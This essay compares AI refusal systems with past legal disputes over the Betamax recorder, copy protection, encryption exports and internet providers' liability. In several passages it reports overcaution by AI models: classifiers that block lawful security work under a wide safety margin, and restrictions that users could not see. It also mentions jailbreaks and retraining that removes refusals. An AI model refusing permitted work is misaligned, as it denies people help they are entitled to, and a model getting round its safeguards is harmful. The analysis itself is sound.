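# AI refusals compared with past disputes over video recorders, copy protection and encryption exports

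## What an AI refusal is and what it is compared with

An AI refusal occurs when the company behind an AI system makes it decline, block or divert a request because of what someone might do with the answer. Companies refuse help with malware and weapons, and in practice also with a fair amount of ordinary professional work that resembles them. Supporters and critics of refusals both cite precedents, including three from the United States: the lawsuit over Sony's Betamax video recorder, the ban on breaking the digital locks on films and software, and the government's former limits on exporting encryption.

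Suppose a security engineer asks a model to find the flaws in some code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost the same example. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone who wants to patch the flaws or from someone who wants to use them to break in. The message alone doesn't show whether the use is lawful, because that depends on who owns the code, what the owner has agreed to, and what the person does with the list of flaws afterwards. An intruder can also write "my", so the word doesn't prove that the person owns the code. Capabilities of this kind are dual use, meaning they can serve lawful or beneficial purposes as well as unlawful or harmful ones.

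Closer attention to wording helps less than one might hope. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two requests for identical actions, one that a model refused and one that it answered. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tests how well the text of prompts predicts refusals. Keywords alone scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while numerical representations of the prompts' meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to react to how close a subject is to attacking, and defenders' questions are very close to it. An analyst who asks how malware stays on a machine is asking for nearly the same knowledge as someone who wants to write it. The paper concludes that models ought to reason about intent and authorization. That might reduce the errors, but even a model that reasoned perfectly would have only the user's word for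 who owns the code.

Providers (the companies that make the tools or run the services) therefore tend to judge what an answer would contain. One way to grade an answer is by how far it would get an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test built from 430 tasks in vulnerable software, splits each task into three steps: explaining the flaw, producing a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and producing a working exploit. The line between the last two steps is blurry because public code collections use the words for them inconsistently. *A Content-Based Framework* proposes weighing five properties: how much the answer contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such a thing, and how technically complex it is. A provider that refuses on this basis is judging a class of requests and has made no finding about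 the person asking.

### The layers of a refusal

The outermost layer is the usage terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities only with the system owner's authorization. Terms can make this distinction because they do not have to detect whether a user is authorized. They do not stop anyone by themselves, but users may lose access for breaking them.

A model learns to decline requests after its initial training on large amounts of text, when its developer trains it further on example answers and rankings of better and worse replies. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. For less clear-cut requests, the company has moved away from simply complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their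 severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help only indirectly. A model trained this way may explain a subject in general terms but leave out the steps someone could act on. In the paper's comparisons, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 against its older o3, the method made models safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful. The method also makes some refusals harder to notice, because the user still gets an answer.

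Classifiers form a separate layer. These are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge risky. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 they run on every request, and they review everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a block over words the user never typed. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to tell four classes of request apart:

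- prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems, which the classifiers should always block;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits, which Anthropic also expected to block until it could better limit access to known good actors;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, of which it allows many requests and blocks "a large fraction";
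- benign uses, such as debugging and patching, which it blocks only by mistake.

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits outright. It also says that in the high-risk class only context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, which is the same problem the engineer faced. It therefore applies what it calls a safety margin, blocking any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. Anthropic accepts more false positives (lawful or harmless requests that the system blocks) in order to miss fewer dangerous requests, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its usage policy accordingly warns that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. However, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reports that in April 2026 a security researcher, Helton, made a request to Anthropic's coding tool and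 received an error message saying he appeared to have violated the policy. He applied for an exemption, and a few days later the company approved him for "dual-use cybersecurity activities".

A classifier can divert a request to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology questions that trip the check go to Claude Opus 5, offensive cybersecurity questions go to the older Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the user which model answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, that model and its successor, Opus 5.5, will scan source code for flaws, but a request to scan binaries, the compiled form in which most commercial software is sold, may be sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no reason for this odd distinction. One plausible reason is that people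 who have the source code are more likely to own the software, though the large amount of open-source code weakens that inference.

Users have not always known about such limits. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that Fable 5 launched with invisible restrictions on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic then made the restrictions visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

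The last layer, account monitoring, covers many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. The company can then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI does something similar for businesses that build on its models. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a user whose suspicious activity exceeds a threshold can temporarily lose access. If the business has not given each user a separate identifier, one user's activity may cause the whole organization to lose access.

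### What survives a download

The five layers together require a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, so the provider handles every request. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the provider, but those files do not include most of the layers. Classifiers, diversion and account monitoring are separate services that surround a model. A company that hosts a downloaded model for its own customers can add such services, but does not have to. The usage terms still apply as a licence, though the developer can no longer enforce them by cutting off access. The effects of training remain because they are in the files themselves, but anyone who has the files can remove the refusals by training the model further.

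This limits what a refusal by a hosted model can achieve. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Anthropic's rules reflect the same expectation. Fable 5 is meant to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to help find those they can. After an outside report described a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in that report. Many less capable models also identified them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic published this while putting Fable 5 back into service, so it had a stake in the result, and the test covered only the flaws in one report. The result may well be different for the hardest flaws, which are the main reason for the blocks.

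### Whose rule it is, and what it forbids

Some of what users experience as refusal is the model's inability to do the task. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) uses a taxonomy that separates requests a model cannot fulfil from those it should not fulfil. In the second group, it lists compliance with the law separately from reasons such as privacy or offensive content. The distinction between law and company policy matters here because a law against breaking into computers does not, by itself, require a toolmaker to refuse to help someone do it.

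Most refusals appear to be the provider's own choice. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a published article and a report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, and it declined; ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. This is one user's experience with one subject, but if the law had required the refusal, the other three would presumably have refused too. Refusals to produce child sexual abuse material come closest to being required by law, because the output itself can be a crime. Governments can also intervene directly. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the United States placed limits on Fable 5 in June 2026. Some arrangements involve both the provider and the government. Anthropic's trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals, and under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* the company and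 the US government together review every new applicant for the highest of three tiers.

Providers also restrict lawful uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list political campaigning, lobbying and academic dishonesty among the forbidden uses, alongside weapons and illicit goods. OpenAI defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, which is ordinary and lawful in any American election. Anthropic bars sexually explicit content, much of which is legal for adults. OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models. It gives the safety reason that capabilities can pass to the new model without the safeguards, but the rule plainly protects its business too. Precedents about unlawful copying are of little use in judging a ban of this sort, but they are more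 relevant to requests that fall into the safety margin. Those requests are lawful and the provider would like to answer them, but it blocks them because it cannot tell them from those it means to refuse.

### The three older disputes

In 1976 two film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax recorder to copy broadcasts at home. The studios argued for secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong someone else commits. In Sony v. Universal City Studios (1984), the Supreme Court decided that selling the recorders did not make Sony liable. Courts have returned to the question with each new copying technology, and the Supreme Court did so again in 2026 in a case about the internet provider Cox.

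The dispute over copy protection concerns restrictions inside the product. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and trafficking in tools that break them. Congress also required the makers of a few kinds of recording device to build in copy controls.

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, raised a question of national security. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government required companies to get a licence before sending strong encryption abroad. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with encryption and three other technologies and finds none of them a perfect match. He advises caution about using the governance of encryption as a model for AI that is easy to obtain and may be very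 dangerous. He also argues that things without physical form are far harder to govern than physical things. The files of an open-weight model have no physical form.

### Four questions

People often cite these disputes as if they had settled one issue, whether toolmakers should police their customers. They dealt with four.

| Older dispute | Question | AI practice people compare with it |
|---|---|---|
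| Video recorders | Is the provider liable for what users do? | Refusing requests for fear of answering for users' misuse |
| Copy controls in recording devices | Must the product contain restrictions? | Training models to decline; running classifiers |
| Digital locks under Section 1201 | May users remove the restrictions? | Banning jailbreaks; retraining open-weight models |
| Encryption exports | Who may receive the product at all? | Trusted access; limits by country or type of customer |

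An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the next. Sony won on liability in 1984, but in the 1998 Act Congress required copy controls in analogue video recorders, the kind of machine the case had been about. The rules against removing a restriction also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its refusals, but they do so in their terms of use, where the usual penalty is losing the account. Section 1201 is a statute, so it also binds people who never agreed to any terms. The closest resemblance is probably in the last row. When Anthropic decides whom to admit to its programme, it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone might divert the capability to others, and both are familiar considerations in export licensing.

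Another mismatch affects every row. In each of the older disputes, a film studio or a government wanted the restriction, and the company that made the recorder or the encryption software generally resisted it. AI providers usually impose the restriction themselves, and the objections come from their customers. No court had to decide whether Sony could choose to sell a recorder that would not record certain films. The older law affects such a choice mostly indirectly, by determining how much legal risk a company takes if it answers every request.

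## What courts decided about recorders, file sharing and internet access

In 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a federal court in California. They argued that Sony was responsible for home taping because it had marketed the Betamax video recorder. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the studios wanted damages, Sony's profits and an injunction that would either have ended sales of the Betamax or required Sony to make it incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts. They asked for nothing from the people who did the taping. One Betamax owner, William Griffiths, was formally a defendant, but he was a client of the studios' law firm and gave evidence for them about his hundred or so tapes.

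### The Betamax case

Much of the trial concerned how people used the recorder. Each side surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and the results were fairly close. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine half or most of the time for time-shifting, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded something they would otherwise have missed. Many owners also kept libraries of tapes, and a quarter fast-forwarded through the advertisements. These uses were harder to defend than time-shifting, which was itself not clearly lawful.

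The studios had more trouble showing that any of this hurt them. Sony's survey found that 81.9% of owners watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83.2% went to the cinema as often as before. The studios admitted they had suffered no actual harm so far. The survey relied on owners' reports from the recorder's early years, so it is better evidence of how people used the recorder in 1978 than of what would happen once most homes had one. But the studios' predictions had even less evidence behind them. The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. Two years later an appeals court reversed him, reasoning that Sony sold the recorder mainly to copy television and that virtually all television was copyrighted. It suggested that Sony might pay the studios a continuing royalty.

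The film industry was also asking Congress for a royalty. On April 12, 1982, Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, spoke to a House subcommittee in support of a bill that would have allowed a charge on makers of recorders and blank tapes, with the proceeds going to American film and television companies. He said the recorder was to the film producer and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". He also argued that if taping reduced the income from films and programmes, producers would invest less, and poor, old and sick people who did not own a recorder would lose the free television they relied on. Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reprints long extracts from his testimony.

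Valenti also estimated, from three days of recordings by 250 households, that the films American owners kept in a year would have a retail value of $3.2 billion. (The transcript gives the number of films as about 6.5 million, which at his price of $50 each comes to only $327 million. His survey figures work out at about 65 million, so a digit is probably missing from the transcript.) He assumed that owners would keep 56 of every 93 films they taped, and he valued each film they kept at the price of a shop-bought cassette. Few people would have paid $50 for most of the films they had taped for free. Congress never imposed the charge on video recorders, and prerecorded tapes later became a large market for the studios.

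The Supreme Court heard the case twice before it ruled for Sony, by five votes to four, on January 17, 1984. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch later, was lawful. First, many copyright owners did not object to it, including the professional sports leagues and Fred Rogers, who made the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. An educational station in Los Angeles listed 107 programmes in its guide and allowed some form of home taping for 58% of them. The two studios accounted for well under 10% of programming, so a victory for them would have affected the makers and viewers of all the rest. Second, Stevens held that taping free broadcasts at home for this purpose, even without permission, was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent, because the studios had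 not shown that it was likely to harm the market for their work.

The Supreme Court still had to decide when a seller is liable for customers who infringe. The Copyright Act has no express rule on infringement by others, so the Court borrowed one from patent law. The Patent Act makes a company liable for selling a component it knows was specially made to infringe a patent, but exempts ordinary articles of commerce "suitable for substantial noninfringing use". Without the exemption, the owner of a patent on one machine could control sales of every common part or material that might be used with it. Justice Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim, which would in effect give copyright owners the exclusive right to distribute video recorders. He therefore held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is merely capable of substantial noninfringing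 uses. He declined to say how much lawful use is enough, because time-shifting was enough by any standard.

This test favors sellers because it depends on what the product can do. A seller keeps its protection even if many customers misuse the product, and it does not have to show that it could not have designed something safer. Sony had done very little to discourage infringement. Its instruction booklet warned that unauthorized recording might be unlawful, but its advertising did not mention the subject.

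Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote for the four dissenters, agreed that the law could not make the manufacturers of typewriters, cameras and photocopiers pay for every misuse. But he wanted liability to depend on actual use. A seller would escape liability if a significant portion of the use was lawful, and would face it if virtually all of the use was infringing, because such a seller knowingly profits from infringement. The trial judge had made no finding on the proportions, so Blackmun would have sent the case back for one. He also thought that time-shifting was not fair use. In his view, the recorder had created a new market of people who want to watch at another time, and the studios were entitled to a share of it. He criticized the word "capable" because "only the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to think of a substantial lawful use for a copying machine.

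Blackmun accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy. He argued that a court could have found Sony liable without stopping the sale of recorders. It could have ordered a royalty, or Sony might have been able to build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the taping of individual programmes. Jamming would have avoided one weakness of AI classifiers, because the recorder would have relied on the broadcaster's marking of each programme instead of estimating which ones to block. But it would still have let broadcasters block the home taping that five justices had just called fair use.

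### Control after the sale

The majority pointed out that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. That mattered because a second kind of secondary liability, vicarious liability, requires that the defendant has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. A dance hall owner is vicariously liable if the band plays copyrighted music without permission, but a landlord who charges a fixed rent and takes no part in what the tenant does is not liable for the tenant's infringement.

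In a 1963 case that the Supreme Court cited, a chain of 23 stores let another company run its record departments and took 10% or 12% of the receipts. When the company sold bootleg records, an appeals court held the chain liable. The judges said that the chain had "the power to police carefully" and that their ruling would encourage it to do so. A defendant in this position can be liable without knowing about the infringement. Blackmun noted that courts had held dance-hall owners liable even though they did not know which songs were protected, and that telling the band to avoid copyrighted music was no defence. Copyright law therefore sometimes imposes something close to a duty to police, but that duty depends on control and profit.

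In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit considered how far that reasoning extended to file sharing. Napster let people copy music from one another's computers. According to the opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Anti-Piracy and Rights Enforcement* (2018), each user's software sent the names of the music files on that user's computer to Napster's servers, which kept them in a central index. When another user searched the index for a song or an artist, the server supplied the internet address of a computer that had the file. The two users' computers then made the copy directly, without the song passing through Napster's machines. The trial court found that as much as 87% of the files might be copyrighted and that the record companies suing Napster might control more than 70%. Napster argued that its users were only sampling music or fetching songs they already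 owned on disc. The judges rejected this defence, partly because users were distributing copies to anonymous strangers.

Unlike Sony, Napster could search its index for infringing titles and shut users out. It also stood to earn more as its audience grew. The appeals court therefore thought the record companies would probably win on vicarious liability. On contributory liability, the judges accepted that file-sharing technology has lawful uses and would not hold Napster liable just for having built it. But they also held that a computer system operator contributes to infringement if it "learns of specific infringing material" on the system and leaves it there, according to Internet Law Treatise's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* Napster's control was crude, since the index contained only file names that users had chosen, and some of those were misspelled or wrong.

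Aimster, a similar service, let people swap files through AOL's instant messaging. Its software encrypted whatever users sent one another, and its owner, John Deep, argued that he therefore could not know which songs they were copying. Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re: Aimster Copyright Litigation*, rejected this argument because the law treats wilful blindness as knowledge. Someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids learning the details is treated as if they knew them. But Posner also wrote that encryption benefits society by protecting privacy, and that a company selling encrypted messaging is not liable merely because some of its customers infringe copyright.

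The record companies also argued before Posner that the Betamax ruling protected only products, not services. A service provider stays in contact with its customers, they said, so it can watch for infringement and cut off infringers, and it should be liable once it knows about the infringement. Posner agreed that the ability to prevent infringement is a factor, but he refused to make it decisive, because where detection is very burdensome, the companies' rule could close down a useful service or put it under copyright owners' control. He gave the example of AOL's messaging system and noted that AOL's parent company owned some of the labels that were suing. He also disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's suggestion that knowing of specific infringements is enough to make a provider liable. Sony had won even though a quarter of Betamax owners had been skipping advertisements, which Posner considered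 infringement.

Deep took an equally extreme position in the other direction, claiming that he was safe because people *could* use Aimster lawfully. Posner answered that such a rule would protect even a service that people used solely to infringe. He wanted courts to estimate how much of the use was lawful. If the infringing use was substantial, the provider would have to show that reducing it would be disproportionately costly. Aimster could not show this, and the injunction against it stood. Of all these opinions, Posner's comes closest to a test of whether a provider made reasonable efforts to prevent misuse. But a company designing a new service can only guess how a judge will later weigh the infringing use against the cost of reducing it.

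The next generation of file-sharing software worked without a central index on the distributor's servers, so its distributors were much less able to find or remove files. An appeals court ruled in their favour. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster (2005), holding that a jury could find two of the distributors liable for inducement, or actively encouraging people to infringe. This ground had little to do with how much control they had. They had promoted their software as a tool for infringement and advertised to users of earlier infringing services. Their revenue also depended on heavy use of the software.

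The Court also counted the distributors' failure to build filters for infringing files as evidence of what they intended. But it added that a court could not find a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement". A missing filter therefore counts against a company only if there is other evidence, such as its marketing, that it wanted people to infringe.

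### The Cox ruling

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies sued it. Sony Music belongs to the same corporate group as the company that made the Betamax. The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal copying and traces it to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each notice identified a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright, so Cox knew far more about particular infringements than Sony had known in 1976.

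After the second infringement notice for an account, Cox sent the subscriber a warning. After more notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber telephoned and heard a warning in person. After thirteen notices, Cox could end the service. According to the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Sony pointed out that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Some Cox employees had also written that they would rather keep the revenue than act on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. Both claims could be true, because a system that stops most people with a warning has little need to disconnect them. The justices did not resolve this dispute because the rule they adopted did not require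 them to.

A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement, judged the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion. That was just under $100,000 for each of the 10,017 works at issue, and the legal maximum was $150,000 per work. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is enough for liability. It rejected the vicarious claim, so it threw out the award and ordered a new calculation of damages for the contributory claim alone.

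On March 25, 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as in Grokster, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses. The second option is based on the Betamax test, which protects sellers of products that are capable of such uses. The claim failed because Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Thomas found the same principle in a 1911 case about an unauthorized film of *Ben Hur*, in which the Court had said that a seller's indifferent knowledge of what a buyer will do is "not enough".

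The ruling probably does away with two ideas from the file-sharing years, although Thomas did not discuss Napster or Aimster. If contributory liability requires inducing infringement or tailoring a service to it, an operator is no longer liable on that theory merely for learning of specific infringing material and leaving it in place. Posner's inquiry into the cost of prevention also loses most of its purpose, because a provider whose service has substantial lawful uses no longer needs to justify failing to prevent unlawful ones. Napster might still lose today on vicarious liability.

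Thomas stressed how little an internet provider can do. It knows which subscriber has which IP address, but if someone in a coffee shop downloads music illegally, it cannot tell which customer did it. It also cannot "directly control" how people use its service. It is hard to say how much of the decision depends on this. Control is not part of either route to liability, so the rule as written would also protect a provider that could see each misuse and stop it. But the Supreme Court was describing a company that could not, and a later court might well consider that difference important. The provider of a hosted AI model handles every request, and lawsuits over generative AI already cite these rulings.

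Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. One of her objections concerned another part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a safe harbour that shields service providers from secondary liability for certain kinds of infringement. To qualify, an internet provider must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not order providers to police their customers. It offered those that did so protection from lawsuits, and the offer was valuable because providers did not know how far their liability extended. (Cox could not use the safe harbour in this case, because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the period in question.)

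Sotomayor argued that the majority had made the safe harbour worthless, because a company that faces no realistic risk of liability has no reason to earn protection from it. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do "anything at all". Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a company that he needs a new internet connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy, and the majority's rule allows the company to sell him one.

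Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences. It imposes no liability on providers that serve known infringers, and it states that failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider's other defences. This is a good answer to the claim that Congress had already made such providers liable, but a much weaker answer to Sotomayor's point about incentives, since a provider can now ignore the safe harbour's conditions with very little legal risk. Providers may still have other reasons to act on notices, but the opinions contain no evidence about how strong those reasons are.

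Sotomayor would have allowed a third basis for liability, taken from the general law of aiding and abetting. It too requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer that from what the defendant knew. Her example is a person who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox was not liable even under this approach, because a notice identified only a connection. The infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some of Cox's customers were small internet companies with thousands of users.

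Her reasoning drew on two cases outside copyright. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by hosting the responsible group's propaganda and failing to remove enough of it. In Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew of some unlawful sales, but Mexico had not shown that they took part in them or tried to make them succeed. These decisions are more useful than Cox for questions about malware or weapons, where copyright's two routes to liability do not apply. They protect a company that is indifferent to what some of its customers do, but are less reassuring for one that knows exactly whom it is helping and with what.

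The Cox ruling also left vicarious liability unchanged. The music companies had lost that part of the case because the appeals court found that Cox earned no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The old test of control and profit therefore still applies. It gives companies a reason not to build better tools for supervising their customers, because such tools may strengthen the argument that a company had the ability to supervise them. The company would still be liable only if it also profited directly from the infringement.

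### No duty to police, and no rule against it

Together, the cases support the fairly narrow proposition that a company selling something with substantial lawful uses does not become a contributory infringer, or acquire a duty to police its customers, merely because it knows some of them will misuse it. The courts also gave some reasons against forcing companies to police customers. The trial judge in the Betamax case refused an injunction partly because it would have stopped people from making recordings that nobody objected to. Disconnecting a shared internet address would similarly punish everyone who uses it. A company that restricts its customers voluntarily can also harm people who did nothing wrong.

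But none of these courts held that policing is wrong, or that a company loses legal protection by trying it. Thomas cited Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had not induced infringement. Cox may now keep its thirteen-notice system or, as Sotomayor observed, abandon it. Its contributory liability will be the same either way, as long as it does not start encouraging people to infringe.

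## Whether the rulings on recorders cover generative AI

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper also claimed that the companies were liable when people used the models to infringe its copyright. Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the claim about users, and opened its argument with Jack Valenti's remark about the Boston strangler. According to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, Microsoft argued that the Times had shown at most that "someone could use a GPT-based product to infringe". Microsoft wrote that the same was true of video recorders, word processors, hard drives and internet connections, and that the Supreme Court had long ago refused to impose liability merely for offering a product with many uses.

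The Times answered in 2024 that the models "are nothing like VCRs". It said the two companies had copied millions of its articles to build their models, whereas Sony had not copied films to build its recorder. The models could also summarize breaking news that readers would otherwise get from the newspaper's site. The Times further argued that Sony would have lost if it had overseen the people who were infringing. The newspaper did not list particular infringements by users, but it cited a press report that OpenAI had paused ChatGPT's web browsing feature after people used it to get past paywalls.

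Most of that answer concerns what the companies did themselves. A court could decide whether training on articles without permission is fair use without deciding whether a provider should watch its customers. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the Times's case in Manhattan together with about a dozen similar ones, had not yet ruled on fair use when he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November 2026.

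The point about oversight does concern customers, and in April 2025 Stein let the Times's claim about users go ahead. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his view that the newspapers' many examples of infringing output, together with "widely publicized" infringement by users, made the claim plausible. OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT has substantial noninfringing uses. Ars Technica's *Judge calls out OpenAI’s “straw man” argument* (2025) reported that Stein thought OpenAI might still be liable because it has a continuing relationship with its users. But he applied a standard based on knowledge, which the Supreme Court rejected in the Cox ruling a year later.

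### Copies inside the model

The Betamax ruling protects a seller from liability for what its customers do. It does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself. *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, argues that the makers of AI models may have done so before anyone types a prompt.

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of its training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization happens during training, so the text is already in the model before the model outputs it. The Copyright Act treats an object as a copy if a person can perceive or reproduce the work from it, even if that takes a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized an article is legally a copy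 of the article. If they are right, the developer made that copy, and a developer that publishes the model's files is also distributing it.

They explicitly reject the comparison with a video recorder. A recorder copies any programme equally well, whereas a model's training makes it much better at producing some outputs than others. Their argument also answers one of OpenAI's early defences, that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to get "highly anomalous" copies of its articles. They argue that determined users may extract a memorized text but did not put it in the model. How hard those users had to work could still matter to fair use, because a copy that hardly anyone can extract is unlikely to replace many newspaper subscriptions.

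The argument applies only to works the model has memorized, and it has to be made separately for each work. Cooper and Grimmelmann themselves say that not all learning is memorization. A model can also draw a recognizable Bart Simpson without reproducing any single picture it was trained on, so film studios rely more on what a model produces than on what its files contain. The argument is also irrelevant to most refusals. A request for help with malware, for example, usually doesn't involve anyone's copyright.

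Even for copyright, a refusal offers only limited protection. A filter on a hosted model may keep a memorized article from reaching users, but the article is still in the model. If the developer releases the model's files, other people get the article, usually without the filter.

### Comparing a model with a recorder

Whether a model resembles a recorder depends partly on how the provider supplies it.

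| | Betamax recorder | Cox's internet access | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copy? | The owner | The subscriber, or someone using the connection | Disputed | Usually the person running it, though the files may already contain copies |
| Does the provider see each use? | No | No, but copyright owners sent notices | Yes | No |
| Can it change the product after the sale? | No | It can warn or disconnect a subscriber | Yes, for every user at once | It can only release a new version |
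| Does it earn more from more use? | No | No, for a flat fee | Depends on the pricing | Usually not |

An open-weight model is fairly close to the Betamax on the last three points, but a hosted model is not. The dispute over who makes the copy matters most for hosted models, because a provider that makes the copy can be liable even if no customer has infringed.

That dispute remains even when the provider runs the machine on its own computers. In 2008, a federal appeals court in New York considered a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision ran for its customers on central servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, not Cablevision. But Cablevision's customers got back the programme they had chosen, whereas someone who uses an image generator supplies a description and the model produces the picture.

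Disney and Universal, which sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, therefore compare its service to a vending machine. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which each side sets out its case, they accuse Midjourney of "rampant, direct copyright infringement". According to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*, they also say that it reproduces their characters even when a prompt doesn't explicitly ask for them. If that is true, it is hard to say that the customer made the copy, though the customer plays a larger part if the prompt names a character such as Shrek.

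Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, raises a different objection in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Users often alter what a model gives them, and he argues that nobody infringes copyright before finishing the work. This is a reasonable point about an artist's working draft, but it is weaker when applied to a service that delivers finished videos.

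When other people can download a model, even the type of claim may be unclear. Artists who sued Stability AI accused it of inducing infringement by distributing its image model, Stable Diffusion, but Stability said this was really a claim of direct infringement. The judge declined to decide which it was in August 2024, because the answer "depends on how Stable Diffusion works" and on what other people do with it, as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported. He postponed the question until the two sides had exchanged evidence.

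AI providers can see how customers use their models, so courts can now get evidence from them that they couldn't get from the makers of video recorders. In the Betamax case, both sides had to survey owners to find out what they taped. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times instead demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls this an invasion of users' privacy, and says that the company appealed, got a ruling and complied with the order. But the logs don't show everything, since a conversation in which a model recites a poem looks the same whether the user plans to teach the poem or sell it on a poster.

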